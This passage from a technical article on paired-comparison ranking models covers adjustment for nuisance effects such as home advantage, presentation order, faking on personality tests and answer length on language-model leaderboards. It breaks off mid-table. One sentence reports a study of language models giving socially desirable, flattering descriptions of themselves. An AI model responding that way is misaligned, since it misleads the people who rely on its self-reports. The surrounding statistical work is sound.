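λ and f are provably identifiable if the comparison graph is connected, f is continuous, f averages zero over the covariates, and the covariates in every comparison are independent draws from one distribution with a density bounded away from zero and infinity. The last condition is the strongest, and it requires the covariates to have the same distribution for every item.

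The algorithm takes a small batch of comparisons, computes how the log-likelihood changes with the scores and the network's weights, and adjusts both together to increase it. After every step it subtracts the average score from each score so that the scores sum to zero. At the end it subtracts the network's average output. Because the weights have fixed limits, only the scores could grow without bound, and a condition like Ford's rules that out.

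For N pairwise comparisons among n items, the errors in both the scores and f are at most of the order of

N^(−β/(2β + d)) + √(n/N),

ignoring logarithms. Here d is the number of covariates and β measures the smoothness of f. The second term is the price of estimating n scores, and the first is the price of not knowing the shape of f. With β = 2 and length as the only covariate, halving the first term takes about six times as much data. With 66 covariates it takes 34 billion times as much. The bound also applies to the best possible fit, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that training a network may stop at a worse one.

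The test uses 21,385 professional tennis matches among 389 men, with 66 covariates. Matches up to June 2023 were used for training, those from the following year for tuning the settings, and those from the year after that for testing the predictions.

| Model | Winners predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 60.7% |
| Player scores and linear covariate effects | 63.4% |
| Neural network without player scores | 63.8% |
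| Player scores and neural network | 64.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from including covariates. Replacing the linear effects with a network adds 1.2 points, and keeping player scores alongside the network adds 0.7.

These results are about prediction, not about separating ability from circumstances. The covariates include height, seeding and recent serving statistics, which depend partly on who is playing, so the model credits a strong server partly through f and partly through λ. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem in their charts of players' careers by plotting the sum of the two.

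Answer length violates the independence condition in the same way, because language models have habitual lengths. If all lengths came from one distribution, models' averages would be nearly equal and R² would be close to zero, so the theory covers the case with little variance inflation. Luo and colleagues say they assume identical distributions mainly to simplify the notation. But the distributions must at least overlap. If one model always writes 400 to 600 words and all the others write 100 to 300, adding 0.5 to f above 400 words and subtracting 0.5 from that model's score leaves every probability unchanged. A straight line would separate the length effect from the model's score by extrapolating from the shorter answers, but a flexible curve can't. The problem is worse for single answers in reward-model data, because each answer has a fixed length.

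### Scores without a Bradley-Terry model

Another approach is to define the score before choosing a statistical model. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines several scores from the probability that one language model beats another on a given prompt. One is a language model's average win probability against all the others. Another is the set of Bradley-Terry scores that comes closest to the log-odds, and it exists even when the Bradley-Terry model is false.

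Any machine learning method can estimate the win probabilities, but simply averaging its predictions carries its errors into the scores. Double machine learning, also called debiased machine learning, adds a correction based on actual votes. If a classifier predicts that A beats B 60% of the time, but A wins only 56% of comparable votes, the correction subtracts four percentage points. It gives more weight to votes on pairs that rarely appear for a given type of prompt. The classifier must also make its predictions for votes it did not train on, so the method splits the data into parts and predicts the votes in each part with a classifier trained on the others.

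The correction greatly improves the coverage of the intervals. In simulations with 3,000 prompts, nominal 95% intervals for the Bradley-Terry scores contained the true value 5% of the time without the correction and 90% with it. For average win probabilities, the figures were 15% and 97%. On 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the uncorrected intervals had almost no width. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, a corrected estimator that assumes it is more precise than one that does not.

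None of this removes the effect of a nuisance attribute. In the Arena analysis, the classifier's inputs describe the prompt, not the length of the answers, so the scores include any preference voters have for longer answers.

### Repeated judges and prompts

The standard errors above assume that votes are independent. Yan shows that the estimates can still converge to the true values without independence, as long as the win totals stay close to their expected values. However, the usual standard errors will be wrong.

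Suppose 500 people cast 20 votes each on the same two models, and any two votes by one person have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the estimated gap between the models rises by a factor of about 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 10,000 votes give about as much information as 5,100 independent ones. Votes are also correlated if many judges see the same answers to a prompt, since a model that answers badly tends to lose most of those votes.

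A length coefficient can lose more precision, because people differ in how much they like long answers. If the length effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 across judges and a study uses 100 judges, the standard error of the average effect can't fall below 0.03, however many votes each judge casts. Combining this with the standard error of 0.02 from the earlier example gives about 0.036. The analyst can allow for this variation by resampling whole judges or whole prompts instead of single votes, or by giving each judge a random effect. Neither approach helps when a single judge model casts all the votes, because its votes contain no information about how much the length effect varies between judges.

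## What has sports ranking shown?

Sports statisticians have adjusted for home advantage for decades. It is a particularly convenient nuisance effect because every team in a league plays both at home and away, so the venue varies while the team stays the same. The league also fixes the venues in advance, so a team's strength doesn't affect how many matches it hosts. The usual definition of home advantage includes this balance, since it requires that home teams win more than half their games "under a balanced home and away schedule". *The cauldron has cooled down* (Leitner, Daumann and colleagues, 2022) quotes this phrase from Courneya and Carron.

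### What a balanced schedule does

Agresti's classic example uses 1987 baseball games among seven teams in the American League's Eastern Division. Each pair met 13 times, and prefmod's *baseball*, a help page for the data, notes that no game could end in a draw. BradleyTerry2's *test baseball*, a script from a software package for these models, reproduces Agresti's results with and without a term for home advantage. The home coefficient is 0.302, so the home team has an estimated 57.5% chance of beating an equal team.

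Adding the home term hardly changes the ranking. With the seven strengths scaled to sum to one, the best team's strength rises from 0.219 to 0.220 and the worst team's falls from 0.045 to 0.044. The standard errors of the scores, about 0.3, are far larger than these changes. When a team hosts seven of its 13 games against a rival, its uncorrected lead includes only about a thirteenth of the home advantage, or 0.02. If it hosted all 13, its lead would include the whole 0.302.

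Football gives a similar result. *Extended Ordered Paired Comparison Models with Application to Football Data* (Tutz and Schauberger, 2014) analyses the 2012/13 season of the Bundesliga, Germany's top division, in which 18 teams play each other once at home and once away. The fitted scores, which allow for home advantage and the strength of opponents, have a correlation of 0.982 with the league points, which allow for neither. With only half the matches, the correlation can be much lower.

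### Do all teams gain equally at home?

Tutz and Schauberger grade each match on a five-point scale, from a home win by at least two goals to an away win by at least two. They estimate a home effect of 0.293, the same for all teams. With this effect, a match between two equal teams has a 41% chance of a home win, 31% of a draw and 28% of an away win.

They also give every team its own home effect, and the estimates vary widely. Hannover ranks fourth at home and 17th away, and Wolfsburg the reverse. The estimated home effect, a team's home score minus its away score, is 1.84 for Hannover and −1.26 for Wolfsburg. Five of the 18 teams appear to have been better away than at home.

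However, each estimate depends on only 17 home matches and 17 away matches. The test for equal home effects gives a statistic of 24.69, compared with about 17 expected by chance alone, so roughly two thirds of the variation between teams could be noise. The p-value is 0.102 on the five-point scale but 0.022 if outcomes are recorded only as win, draw or loss.

The 2015/16 season is another reason to distrust the individual estimates. Schauberger and Tutz fit two models with a penalty that merges teams with similar home effects. The first, which includes distance run and ball possession, gives every team the same home effect. The second uses the players' market value instead and sorts the teams into seven groups, with Wolfsburg now in the best one. The common effect is much more stable. Schauberger, Groll and Tutz (2016), in *Modeling Football Results in the German Bundesliga Using Match-specific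 Covariates*, estimate it at 0.265 for that season. Teams may well differ in how much they gain at home, but one season isn't enough to show which teams gain most.

### Chess players of different strength

Glickman had far more data for testing whether order effects and ties are constant, with 24,888 games from 14 US Chess Opens between 2006 and 2019. The tournaments had 6,075 entries, with about eight games per player. An earlier analysis of 19,453 games between masters had suggested that stronger players draw more often, with weaker evidence that they also gain more from playing white.

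Let m be the average score of the two players. Glickman's model replaces the constant order shift δ with (α₀ + α₁m)/2, and the constant tie parameter ν with exp(β₀ + β₁m). If α₁ and β₁ are both zero, this is David's model. A player rated 1500 has a score of 0, and each point of score corresponds to about 174 rating points.

Glickman compares six versions using the deviance information criterion (DIC), which measures fit with a penalty for complexity. Lower values are better, and analysts usually treat a difference of more than two or three as meaningful.

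| Draw parameter | White's advantage varies | White's advantage constant | No advantage for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with strength | 43,821 | 44,086 | 43,956 |
| Constant | 44,553 | 44,658 | 44,713 |

The full model's DIC is 837 points lower than that of the model with two constant effects. Most of the improvement comes from letting the draw parameter vary, which lowers the DIC by 572 to 757 points in every column. The estimate of β₁ is clearly positive, at 0.120 with a 95% interval of 0.103 to 0.138.

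The results for White's advantage are harder to believe. In the top row, the model with a constant advantage does worse than the model with none, although the full model's estimate of α₀ is about ten standard errors above zero. The interval for α₁ runs from 0.000 to 0.074, so fixing it at zero should raise DIC by a few points, not 265. DIC's complexity penalty may be imprecise because the software estimates it by simulation in a model with thousands of player scores. Still, these data are good evidence that White has an advantage and weak evidence that it grows with strength.

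White's advantage is modest. When both players have a score of 0, White's odds of winning are 1.20 to 1, or 54.5% of the games that have a winner. When both have a score of 2, the odds are 1.24 to 1, or 55.4%.

The paper overstates how much more often stronger players draw. Ignoring White's advantage, it gives a draw probability of 0.238 for two players with a score of 0 and 0.489 for two with a score of 2. The first figure is right, but the calculation of the second leaves the players' score of 2 out of the formula. In the model's equation, the weight of a draw relative to a win is exp(−0.471 + 0.120 × 2) = 0.794, so the probability is 0.794/2.794 = 0.284, an increase of about five percentage points rather than 25. For the model to predict 0.489, both players would need ratings of about 3,100, higher than any human has reached.

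### Pairings and strengths that change

The US Open is a Swiss tournament, in which organisers pair players who have had similar results so far. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual theory assumes that which players are compared doesn't depend on their strength. A Swiss tournament violates this assumption, because players who keep winning face stronger opponents.

Maximum likelihood estimation can still work if the pairings depend only on earlier results in the data, because the pairing probabilities then don't involve the unknown scores, and including them would not change the estimates. The usual standard errors are less reliable, and the argument fails if organisers use information about competitors' strength that the analyst lacks.

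Organisers of Swiss tournaments also use players' ratings, and Glickman's main analysis centres the prior for each player's score on their pre-tournament rating. Replacing these priors with a single one for all players raises the full model's DIC by almost 10,000, more than ten times the reduction from letting the draw and colour effects vary. The ratings help because they summarise many earlier games, and eight games are too few to measure a player well.

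The pairings also complicate the result on draws. Strong players tend to meet late in the tournament, when a draw may be enough for a prize. Some of their extra draws could therefore come from the standings rather than from their strength.

Strength also changes over time. Glickman treats someone who enters five Opens as five different players, which allows strength to change between years but doesn't use one year's results to estimate strength in the next. Fang and colleagues describe models in which each score is a function of time.

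If a model ignores such changes, they can look like home advantage. Suppose a football team hosts a rival in autumn and visits the same rival in spring, after its own score has fallen by 0.4. If the true home effect is 0.3, a model that assumes constant scores would estimate it as 0.5, which is half the difference between the team's log-odds of winning the two matches. Over a full league season this error mostly cancels, because the team also visits some rivals in autumn and hosts them in spring.

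### Matches without crowds

Researchers can estimate the home coefficient precisely without knowing why home teams do better. The crowd may encourage the players or influence the referee, the visitors may be tired from travelling, and the home team knows the ground. The pandemic let researchers test the role of the crowd, because many leagues played in empty stadiums while visiting teams still travelled.

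Leitner and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of football without crowds. By their count, ten concluded that home advantage fell strongly, eight that it fell, two that it fell slightly and six that it did not change. One study, by McCarrick and colleagues, covered 15 leagues and found that the home team's lead fell from 0.39 points per match to 0.22. *The impact of crowd effects on home advantage of football matches* (Wang and Qin, 2023) reviewed 28 articles and also found an overall reduction, but with differences between countries.

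*Estimating the change in soccer's home advantage during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Benz and Lopez, 2020) analyses 17 leagues separately, and those differences are large. Its home coefficient is the logarithm of the ratio of home goals to away goals between equal teams. The German figure of 0.239, for example, means the home team scores 27% more goals than an equal away team. The table shows six of the leagues.

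| Top division | With crowds | Without crowds | Matches without crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0.161 | −0.202 | 63 |
| Germany | 0.239 | −0.024 | 82 |
| Greece | 0.409 | 0.167 | 58 |
| England | 0.246 | 0.264 | 92 |
| Italy | 0.204 | 0.292 | 124 |
| Switzerland | 0.180 | 0.362 | 65 |

Home advantage fell in 11 leagues and rose in six. The average across all 17 fell from 0.26 to 0.19, a smaller drop than in McCarrick's study, where it nearly halved. The probabilities that Benz and Lopez report imply a standard error of about 0.1 for a typical league's change, so chance could explain much of the variation between leagues, though probably not all. *Home advantage of European major football leagues under COVID-19 pandemic* (Konaka, 2021) used paired comparisons and likewise found a negative home effect in Germany and no significant change in England.

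Some of the disagreement between studies may come from their statistical methods. Most of the studies that Benz and Lopez list used linear regression. Benz and Lopez simulated seasons with 20 teams and found that a linear regression missed the true home advantage by 0.38 to 0.55 goals on average, while a paired comparison model missed it by 0.06 to 0.09. The regression gave each team one effect at home and another away, and a common home effect isn't identifiable alongside those. The software therefore probably estimated the home advantage of a single reference team, which would explain an error of that size.

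The effect of crowds on home advantage also varies among other sports. Leitner and colleagues report that home teams in NBA basketball won 58.65% of games with crowds and 50.60% without. Studies of baseball and American football found hardly any effect. *Home advantage and crowd attendance* (2021) examined 1,027 rugby union matches from 11 tournaments and found that home teams won less often without crowds.

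Argentina's football authorities had banned visiting supporters for years before the pandemic. Fioravanti, Delbianco and Tohmé (2023) found in *Visitors Out!* that this ban helped the top five teams during its first two years. When the pandemic kept home supporters out too, playing at home became a disadvantage for most teams.

Crowds evidently matter in some leagues, but matches in empty stadiums don't establish how. Of the 26 studies in Leitner's review, 14 proposed referee bias as a cause and 14 proposed the crowd's effect on emotion and motivation. Benz and Lopez found that the home team's advantage in yellow cards probably shrank in 15 of 17 leagues, which suggests referee bias. But while crowds were absent, teams were also returning from a long break with little training, and *Impact of COVID-19 on English Football Premier League* notes that outbreaks often forced them to change their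 line-ups.

Home advantage has two main explanations. If the referee favours the home team, the result overstates how well that team played, but if the crowd makes the players run harder, the home team really did play better that day. A single home coefficient includes both effects.

### A team doesn't choose its venue

Analysts ranking teams usually don't need to know what causes the home effect. To estimate how teams would do at a neutral ground, they can subtract the whole effect, because neither team would have a home crowd or a familiar pitch there. But the cause matters for answer length, because the extra words in a longer answer may be useful.

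Length is also harder to separate from answer quality than home advantage is from team strength. A league schedules good and bad teams to play at home equally often, so differences in strength can't easily be mistaken for home advantage. But a writer chooses the length of an answer, often based on how much there is to say.

Ball possession is a closer parallel, because it depends partly on how a match is going. In Schauberger and Tutz's first model for 2015/16, almost every team had worse results when it had more of the ball. One possible reason is that keeping the ball is a poor tactic. Another is that a team that falls behind may get more of the ball because its opponents drop back to defend. We can't tell from the coefficient alone how much each explanation contributes.

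A club's budget is probably the best sports analogy for the length of a single answer, because both are static covariates: the budget stays the same all season, and the answer's length is fixed. Tutz and Schauberger estimate that an extra 100 million euros raises a team's score by 2.16, and that a linear function of budget explains about half the variation in scores. Separating the effect of a static covariate from the team's own score requires an extra assumption. Tutz and Schauberger call the usual assumption, that the remaining differences between teams are unrelated to budget, "certainly not realistic", since money may be the main source of a team's strength. They penalise those differences instead, which also favours attributing success to money.

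After this adjustment, Bayern Munich, which won the league with 91 points, is in the same group as Eintracht Frankfurt, with 51, and Mainz, with 42. This grouping may be a fair measure of what each club achieved with its money, but Bayern was still by far the best team.

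## What has psychological measurement shown?

Unlike sports statisticians, who have to work with a league's schedule, psychologists can choose which items to compare, in what order, and which judges to use. This lets them keep some nuisance effects out of the data instead of adjusting for them afterwards.

### Order effects in tasting, lifting and listening

In a paired taste test, a consumer tries one product, clears the palate, tries another and says which is better. Market researchers have known for decades that the order affects the choice. When Berdy pooled six tests of cakes and breakfast cereal in 1969, two thirds of the tasters chose whichever product they tried first.

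The direction of the effect is less predictable. *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater* (Hunt, 1993) describes a review by Penny, Hunt and Twyman of 463 tests of food, toiletries and household products. The first product did better in 31% of the tests and the second in 36%, with no difference in the rest. The reviewers counted a margin of two percentage points as an effect and didn't report sample sizes. With 200 participants, chance alone would produce a margin of that size in most tests.

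Mitchell tested four pairs of whiskies in 1956, ranging from identical to very different, and found that the preference for the first glass grew as the whiskies became more alike. Day later proposed that people who can't tell two products apart fall back on other cues. But a constant order effect would produce the same pattern, since it changes more choices when tasters have weaker preferences. A shift of 0.2 in log-odds toward the first glass raises its share of choices from 50% to 55% if the whiskies are identical, but only to 50.9% if they are very different and half the tasters prefer each one by 3 in log-odds.

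The standard precaution is to serve each product first to half of the tasters. Hunt points out that this neutralises the order effect without eliminating it, so the effect is still worth estimating. It can be estimated from an experiment by Beaver and Gokhale, which Wickelmaier's software manual, *Elimination-by-Aspects Models*, includes as example data. Fifty people judged which of two bottles filled with lead shot felt heavier. The 100-gram bottle was chosen by 44 of them when it came after the 90-gram one, but by only 36 when it came first. The log-odds of choosing it are 1.99 and 0.94. Their average, 1.47, estimates the perceived difference in weight, and half the difference between them, 0.52, estimates the order effect in favour of the second bottle.

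*Multi-Attribute Probabilistic Choice Models* (Wickelmaier, 2009) estimates an order effect for a whole set of items. Thirty-nine listeners compared eight ways of reproducing music, including mono, stereo and five-channel sound, and chose the more enveloping of each pair. The researchers balanced the order of presentation. Coming second multiplied a sound's odds of being chosen by 1.355, with a standard error of 0.103, so listeners would choose the second of two equally enveloping sounds 57.5% of the time.

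The model with one score per format and a common order effect fitted poorly (p = 0.006). Wickelmaier then allowed for listeners judging formats differently when distinct instruments play behind them. This improved the fit but changed the order multiplier only from 1.355 to 1.361. Balancing probably kept the multiplier stable, because it makes order almost unrelated to which formats are being compared, so an error in the scores has little effect on the order estimate.

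The same listeners also compared the sounds on other attributes and on overall preference. The second sound had the advantage on seven of the nine questions, but the first had the advantage on distance, and order made no difference for brightness. An evaluator who asks about accuracy, clarity and tone should therefore estimate a separate order effect for each.

### Groups of judges with different scales

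The Vienna university study is a standard example of a model that includes judges' characteristics. Dittrich, Hatzinger and Katzenbeisser (1998) showed how to include categorical characteristics, such as whether a student knows Italian, by modelling the number of students of each type who make each choice. Each type can then have its own score for each university.

These differences can be large. London beat Milan by 221 votes to 56 in the whole sample, but in Cattelan's model of the same data, knowing Italian adds 1.004 to Milan's score. London leads Milan by 0.98 among students who know English but not Italian, and trails by 0.03 among those who know both languages. The overall result therefore depends on how many Italian speakers took part, and students at a different business school might have split much more evenly.

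Dittrich and colleagues' approach requires the analyst to decide which of the judges' characteristics matter. Bradley-Terry trees, a 2011 method by Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, search the data for these characteristics and fit a separate model to each group of judges. The algorithm tests whether the scores change with each recorded characteristic and splits the judges where the change is clearest. It then repeats the test within each group until it finds no further change.

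In Wickelmaier's survey, 192 people judged which of two drugs was more dangerous to their health. Younger men rated heroin about 13 times as dangerous as alcohol, while men over 30 rated it about 8 times as dangerous, and a test rejected a common scale for the two groups (p = 0.0003). Trees are used to detect this kind of difference, but a tree would also have had to locate the age boundary, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

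A tree can also produce groups that exist only by chance, so Cattelan advises care in setting the significance level and the minimum group size. It can split only on recorded variables. If the important difference is unrecorded, such as whether a judge reads every word or skims, a latent class model may do better because it infers the groups from the choices.

The published trees estimate a separate score for each item in each group, but Cattelan thinks they could be extended to models with covariates. A length term in each group would then show whether experts, for example, care less about length than other judges, but not whose preferences the score should follow. The statistical theory also lags behind practice. Fang and colleagues leave differences between judges out of most of their survey because many of the foundations "remain largely open".

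### Repeated choices by the same judge

A student who particularly likes Barcelona will tend to choose it in all five of its comparisons, so those choices aren't independent. Cattelan reviews models that account for this by giving each student a personal score for each university. These scores vary around each university's average and can be correlated, so that students who like one university more than average also tend to like another more than average.

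In the Vienna data, the estimated correlation between students' preferences for Barcelona and Milan is 0.72, and for Barcelona and St. Gallen it is −0.30. These correlations largely explain why the simpler tie model didn't fit the number of undecided students. Cattelan's estimates for the correlated model imply that 19% would have no preference between Barcelona and Milan and 10% between Barcelona and St. Gallen, which is much closer to the actual 22% and 8% than the simpler model came. A student who likes Barcelona usually likes Milan too, so the difference in how much they like each is often too small to notice, even though the tie threshold is the same for every pair.

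The correlations are only partly identifiable. A student who likes every university a little more makes the same choices, so this general enthusiasm can't be measured from the data. Cattelan gives two sets of correlations that fit equally well. The correlation between Barcelona and London is 0.06 in one and −0.06 in the other, so even its sign depends on a convention.

Fitting such a model takes a lot of computation. The full likelihood for the Vienna data requires a five-dimensional integral for each of the 303 students, or a 15-dimensional one if the analyst works with the 15 comparisons instead of the universities' scores. Cattelan instead multiplies the probabilities of each pair of choices by the same student, which requires only two-dimensional integrals. In a demanding simulation with 100 judges, this method's largest average bias was 16%, compared with 44% for an older approximation.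 Software has since made simpler versions of the model easier to use. *Bayesian paired comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021) provides a program that can combine ties, judges' characteristics and variation between judges in one model.

### Questionnaires that are harder to fake

Job applicants have a reason to give flattering answers on a personality test, and they can do so simply by agreeing that they finish what they start. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, cite three earlier meta-analyses in which applicants scored an average of 0.30, 0.53 and 0.70 standard deviations higher than people with nothing at stake.

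A forced-choice questionnaire instead asks which of two or more statements describes the applicant better, and its designers choose statements that people consider equally desirable. Suppose the wish to look good adds b·dᵢ to the appeal of statement i, where dᵢ is its desirability and b is how much the applicant cares. The effect on a choice between statements i and k is then

b(dᵢ − dₖ),

which is zero if the two are equally desirable. This is the usual covariate term, except that the designer has made the covariate difference zero instead of estimating its coefficient. The method therefore works even if b varies from one applicant to the next. It would also work if the effect of desirability were curved, since equal values still cancel.

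Comparing two statements removes some other biases even when the statements aren't matched. Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, notes that ratings are vulnerable to leniency and to a habit of agreeing with any statement. These tendencies add the same amount to both statements' scores, so they cancel in the difference.

The person's general level can be lost too. The traditional scoring method gives a trait a point each time the respondent chooses its statement. If every choice is between different traits, everyone receives the same total number of points, and a high score on one trait forces a low score on another. These scores, which psychologists call ipsative, show whether someone is more conscientious than sociable, but not whether that person is more conscientious than another applicant, which is what an employer wants to know.

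### Recovering the level of a trait

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares proposed the Thurstonian item response model in 2011 to solve this problem. A person with level T on the trait that statement i measures finds that the statement has appeal

uᵢ = mᵢ + wᵢT + eᵢ.

Here mᵢ is the statement's general appeal, wᵢ is how strongly the trait affects it, and eᵢ is normal noise with variance sᵢ². The person chooses the statement with the greater appeal. If statement i measures trait a and statement k measures trait b, the probability of choosing i is

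Φ((mᵢ − mₖ + wᵢTₐ − wₖT_b) / √(sᵢ² + sₖ²)).

This is the Thurstone model with scores that depend on the respondent. To identify it, the analyst fixes each trait's mean at 0 and its variance at 1 across respondents. Only the difference between mᵢ and mₖ matters, so each pair needs one constant. If the statements come in pairs, the data determine only the sum of the two noise variances relative to the other terms, so the analyst sets that sum to 1. With blocks of three, fixing one of the three variances is enough.

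Designers often prefer larger blocks because they yield more comparisons. The inventory in *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)* has 25 blocks of three statements, and the analysis turns each block into three pairwise choices. Jansen and Schulze (2023), in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, call blocks efficient but also a simplification of the original models. Respondents don't compare statements from different blocks, so only the traits connect one block to another. Annotators likewise rarely compare answers to different prompts.

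Whether the model can recover a person's level depends on the wording of the statements. In the example below, Anna's conscientiousness is 1 and her sociability is 0, and Ben is one unit higher on both. Each pair has one statement about conscientiousness, with w = 1, and one about sociability. The statements have the same general appeal, and their noise variances sum to 1.

| w of the sociability statement | Anna chooses the conscientious statement | Ben chooses it |
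|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 92% |
| −1 | 84% | 99.9% |

In the first row, Ben's higher level cancels out, so no number of such pairs would distinguish him from Anna. Unequal effects help a little. The last pair works best, because its sociability statement is reversed, as in "I avoid parties". But a reversed statement is usually less flattering, so it is hard to match with a positive one. The pairs that best measure a person's level therefore tend to be the easiest to fake.

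*Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020) used simulations to test whether measuring many traits at once would solve the ipsativity problem, as researchers had hoped. When all the statements pointed in the same direction, scores from the Thurstonian model remained partly ipsative even with 30 traits. The model did well under ideal conditions, but its reliability was too low in most conditions that resembled real use.

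*Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* explores, by simulation, combining forced choices with ordinary ratings. The ratings can supply the missing level, but they also give applicants another chance to exaggerate.

### How well matching resists faking

Martínez and Salgado conclude that forced-choice inventories resist faking, but how well they do so depends on the format. Faking raised conscientiousness scores by 1.27 standard deviations on fully ipsative inventories, where trait scores add up to a fixed total, and by 0.49 on quasi-ipsative ones, where a gain on one trait need not mean a loss on another. The estimates for the two formats come from different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. Faking was also greater in experiments than among real applicants.

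Individual studies differ on whether forced choice resists faking better than ratings do. Christiansen and colleagues found a faking effect of 0.26 with forced choice and 0.96 with ratings, while Heggestad and colleagues found that faking affected both formats to a similar degree.

One reason matching might fail is that desirability depends on the job. "I check my work carefully" and "I make friends easily" may be equally attractive to people in general, but an applicant for an accounting job can guess which one the employer prefers. If that guess adds 0.6 to the appeal of the first statement relative to the second, an applicant who would honestly choose each half the time will choose the first 73% of the time.

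The newer item response model hasn't consistently improved predictions of performance either. Martínez and Salgado cite a study by Brown and Maydeu-Olivares in which the model's scores had correlations with outcomes that were 0.09 higher on average than those of traditional scores. But a small meta-analysis by Fisher and colleagues, with 611 people, found a correlation of 0.38 for traditional scores and zero for item response scores. The traditional scores came from a quasi-ipsative inventory, so they may already have contained some information about people's general levels.

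Researchers now use the same design on language models, which can also give flattering descriptions of themselves. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) gives models 30 pairs of statements matched on desirability, collects answers on a seven-point scale that runs from one statement to the other, and fits a logistic version of the Thurstonian model.

### Comparing school essays

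In comparative judgement, examiners grade schoolwork using paired comparisons. Each examiner reads two pieces and picks the better one overall, without a marking scheme for individual points. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the choices into a scale.

The scales are often highly reliable, where reliability is the estimated share of the variation in scores that isn't due to estimation error. Humphry and Heldsinger (2019) and McGrane and colleagues (2018) report values above 0.95 for school essays. A meta-analysis by Verhavert and colleagues found that reaching 0.9 takes about 26 to 37 comparisons per piece. Examiners can also compare one aspect at a time, such as vocabulary. Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut examine this approach alongside whole-text judgements of young learners' English in *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements*.

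High reliability doesn't show that examiners are judging the right thing, because a bias they share also raises reliability. If true quality has a variance of 1 and estimation error has a variance of 0.25, reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.80. If all the examiners also like neat handwriting, and this adds a variance of 0.5 unrelated to quality, reliability rises to 1.5/1.75 = 0.86.

*Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (Chambers and Cunningham, 2022) tested for such biases directly. Ten experienced examiners ranked physical education exam scripts in packs of four. For each of four features, ten scripts had two versions that differed in that feature but deserved the same mark. No examiner saw both versions of a script. The intervals below were calculated from the reported standard errors.

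| Change to the script | Change in score (log-odds) | 95% interval | Approximate marks out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer handwriting | 0.93 | −0.02 to 1.88 | 4.7 |
| Wrong answers replaced with blanks | −1.04 | −1.92 to −0.16 | −5.2 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | 0.25 | −0.45 to 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Tidier appearance | 0.19 | −1.28 to 1.66 | 1.0 |

An advantage of 0.93 means that the clearer copy would beat an equally good script 72% of the time. Six of the ten examiners commented on handwriting while the researchers observed them, and two said in a survey afterwards that it was a potential issue they had tried to ignore. With only ten scripts per feature, the intervals for spelling and appearance are too wide to support Chambers and Cunningham's conclusion that these features have little influence. Both intervals include effects as large as the estimate for handwriting. Combining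 the spelling result with an earlier experiment by Bramley, *The effect of manipulating features of examinees scripts on their perceived quality*, gives better evidence on language. The quality of written English also made little difference in that experiment.

Neither experiment varied length on its own. The comparison of wrong answers with blanks comes closest, because both earn no marks. Scripts with the wrong answers left in still scored about five marks higher. Examiners may have rewarded the extra text itself, read a blank as a clearer sign of ignorance, or given credit for trying. Length could matter more in essays, where it varies a great deal. The 150 English essays in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* (2018) ranged from one page to seven.

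### Matching pairs or adjusting scores

An evaluator of language models can copy the forced-choice design by comparing only answers of similar length, as Hu and colleagues did with their length bands. Length is easier to match than desirability because a computer can count words and the count doesn't depend on the job.

Matching answers by length also works better when judges differ. Suppose an extra hundred words adds 0.4 to an answer's log-odds of being preferred among ordinary readers and nothing among experts. If there are equal numbers of both, an adjustment based on the average effect subtracts about 0.2 for those hundred words. This is too little for the ordinary readers and too much for the experts, so a model that experts judge more often will get the wrong score. Matching avoids this error because answers of equal length need no length adjustment for either group.

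Pairs matched on length contain no information about the effect of length, so they can't be used to tell whether 400 words would serve readers better than 200. If the evaluator later decides that some of the extra length was useful, they can restore part of the credit for it with an adjusted model, but they can't calculate that credit from votes on matched pairs.

Matching answers on length can make other nuisances more important. If better answers tend to be longer, answers of equal length will tend to be closer in quality, and presentation order affects close comparisons most. Formatting and a confident tone can also decide a close comparison, so the evaluator would have to match on those too or adjust for them.

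## What changes when language-model leaderboards adjust for style?

Each language model on a leaderboard writes many answers of different lengths, so length isn't a static covariate and analysts can estimate its coefficient from the votes. The leaderboard then uses that coefficient to correct the scores of models that habitually write more or less than others. This correction assumes that voters value an extra hundred words the same whether the length varies with the prompt or comes from a model's habits.

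A length-adjusted score could easily be wrong about how voters would rate a model if its answers were shorter. Suppose answers in the data mostly run long when the prompt needs it, so that an extra hundred words adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning. One model also ends every answer with a hundred words of stock advice, which adds only 0.05. The adjustment subtracts 0.3 for those words, so it rates the model 0.25 lower than voters would if the advice were cut.

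### Chatbot Arena's style control

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression behind Chatbot Arena, which the LMSYS research group then ran. One is the answer's length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The others are its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages, counted from Markdown, the markup that chat programs display as formatting. The log-odds that the left-hand model wins become

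λ_left − λ_right + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + z₃v₃ + z₄v₄,

where each z is a normalised version of

(x_left − x_right) / (x_left + x_right).

Dividing by the sum makes the measure depend on the ratio of the two lengths instead of their difference. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

Because the length covariate is the difference between two answers' lengths divided by their sum, its coefficient would be identifiable even if each model always wrote answers of its own fixed length. With lengths of 400, 200 and 100 tokens, the covariate is 0.33 for 400 against 200 and for 200 against 100, but 0.6 for 400 against 100. Differences in model scores add up, which would require 0.67, so they can't reproduce this pattern exactly. An estimate based only on this mismatch would depend entirely on having chosen the right formula. Real answers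 from the same model vary in length, so the estimate doesn't have to rely on it.

LMSYS fitted the model with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
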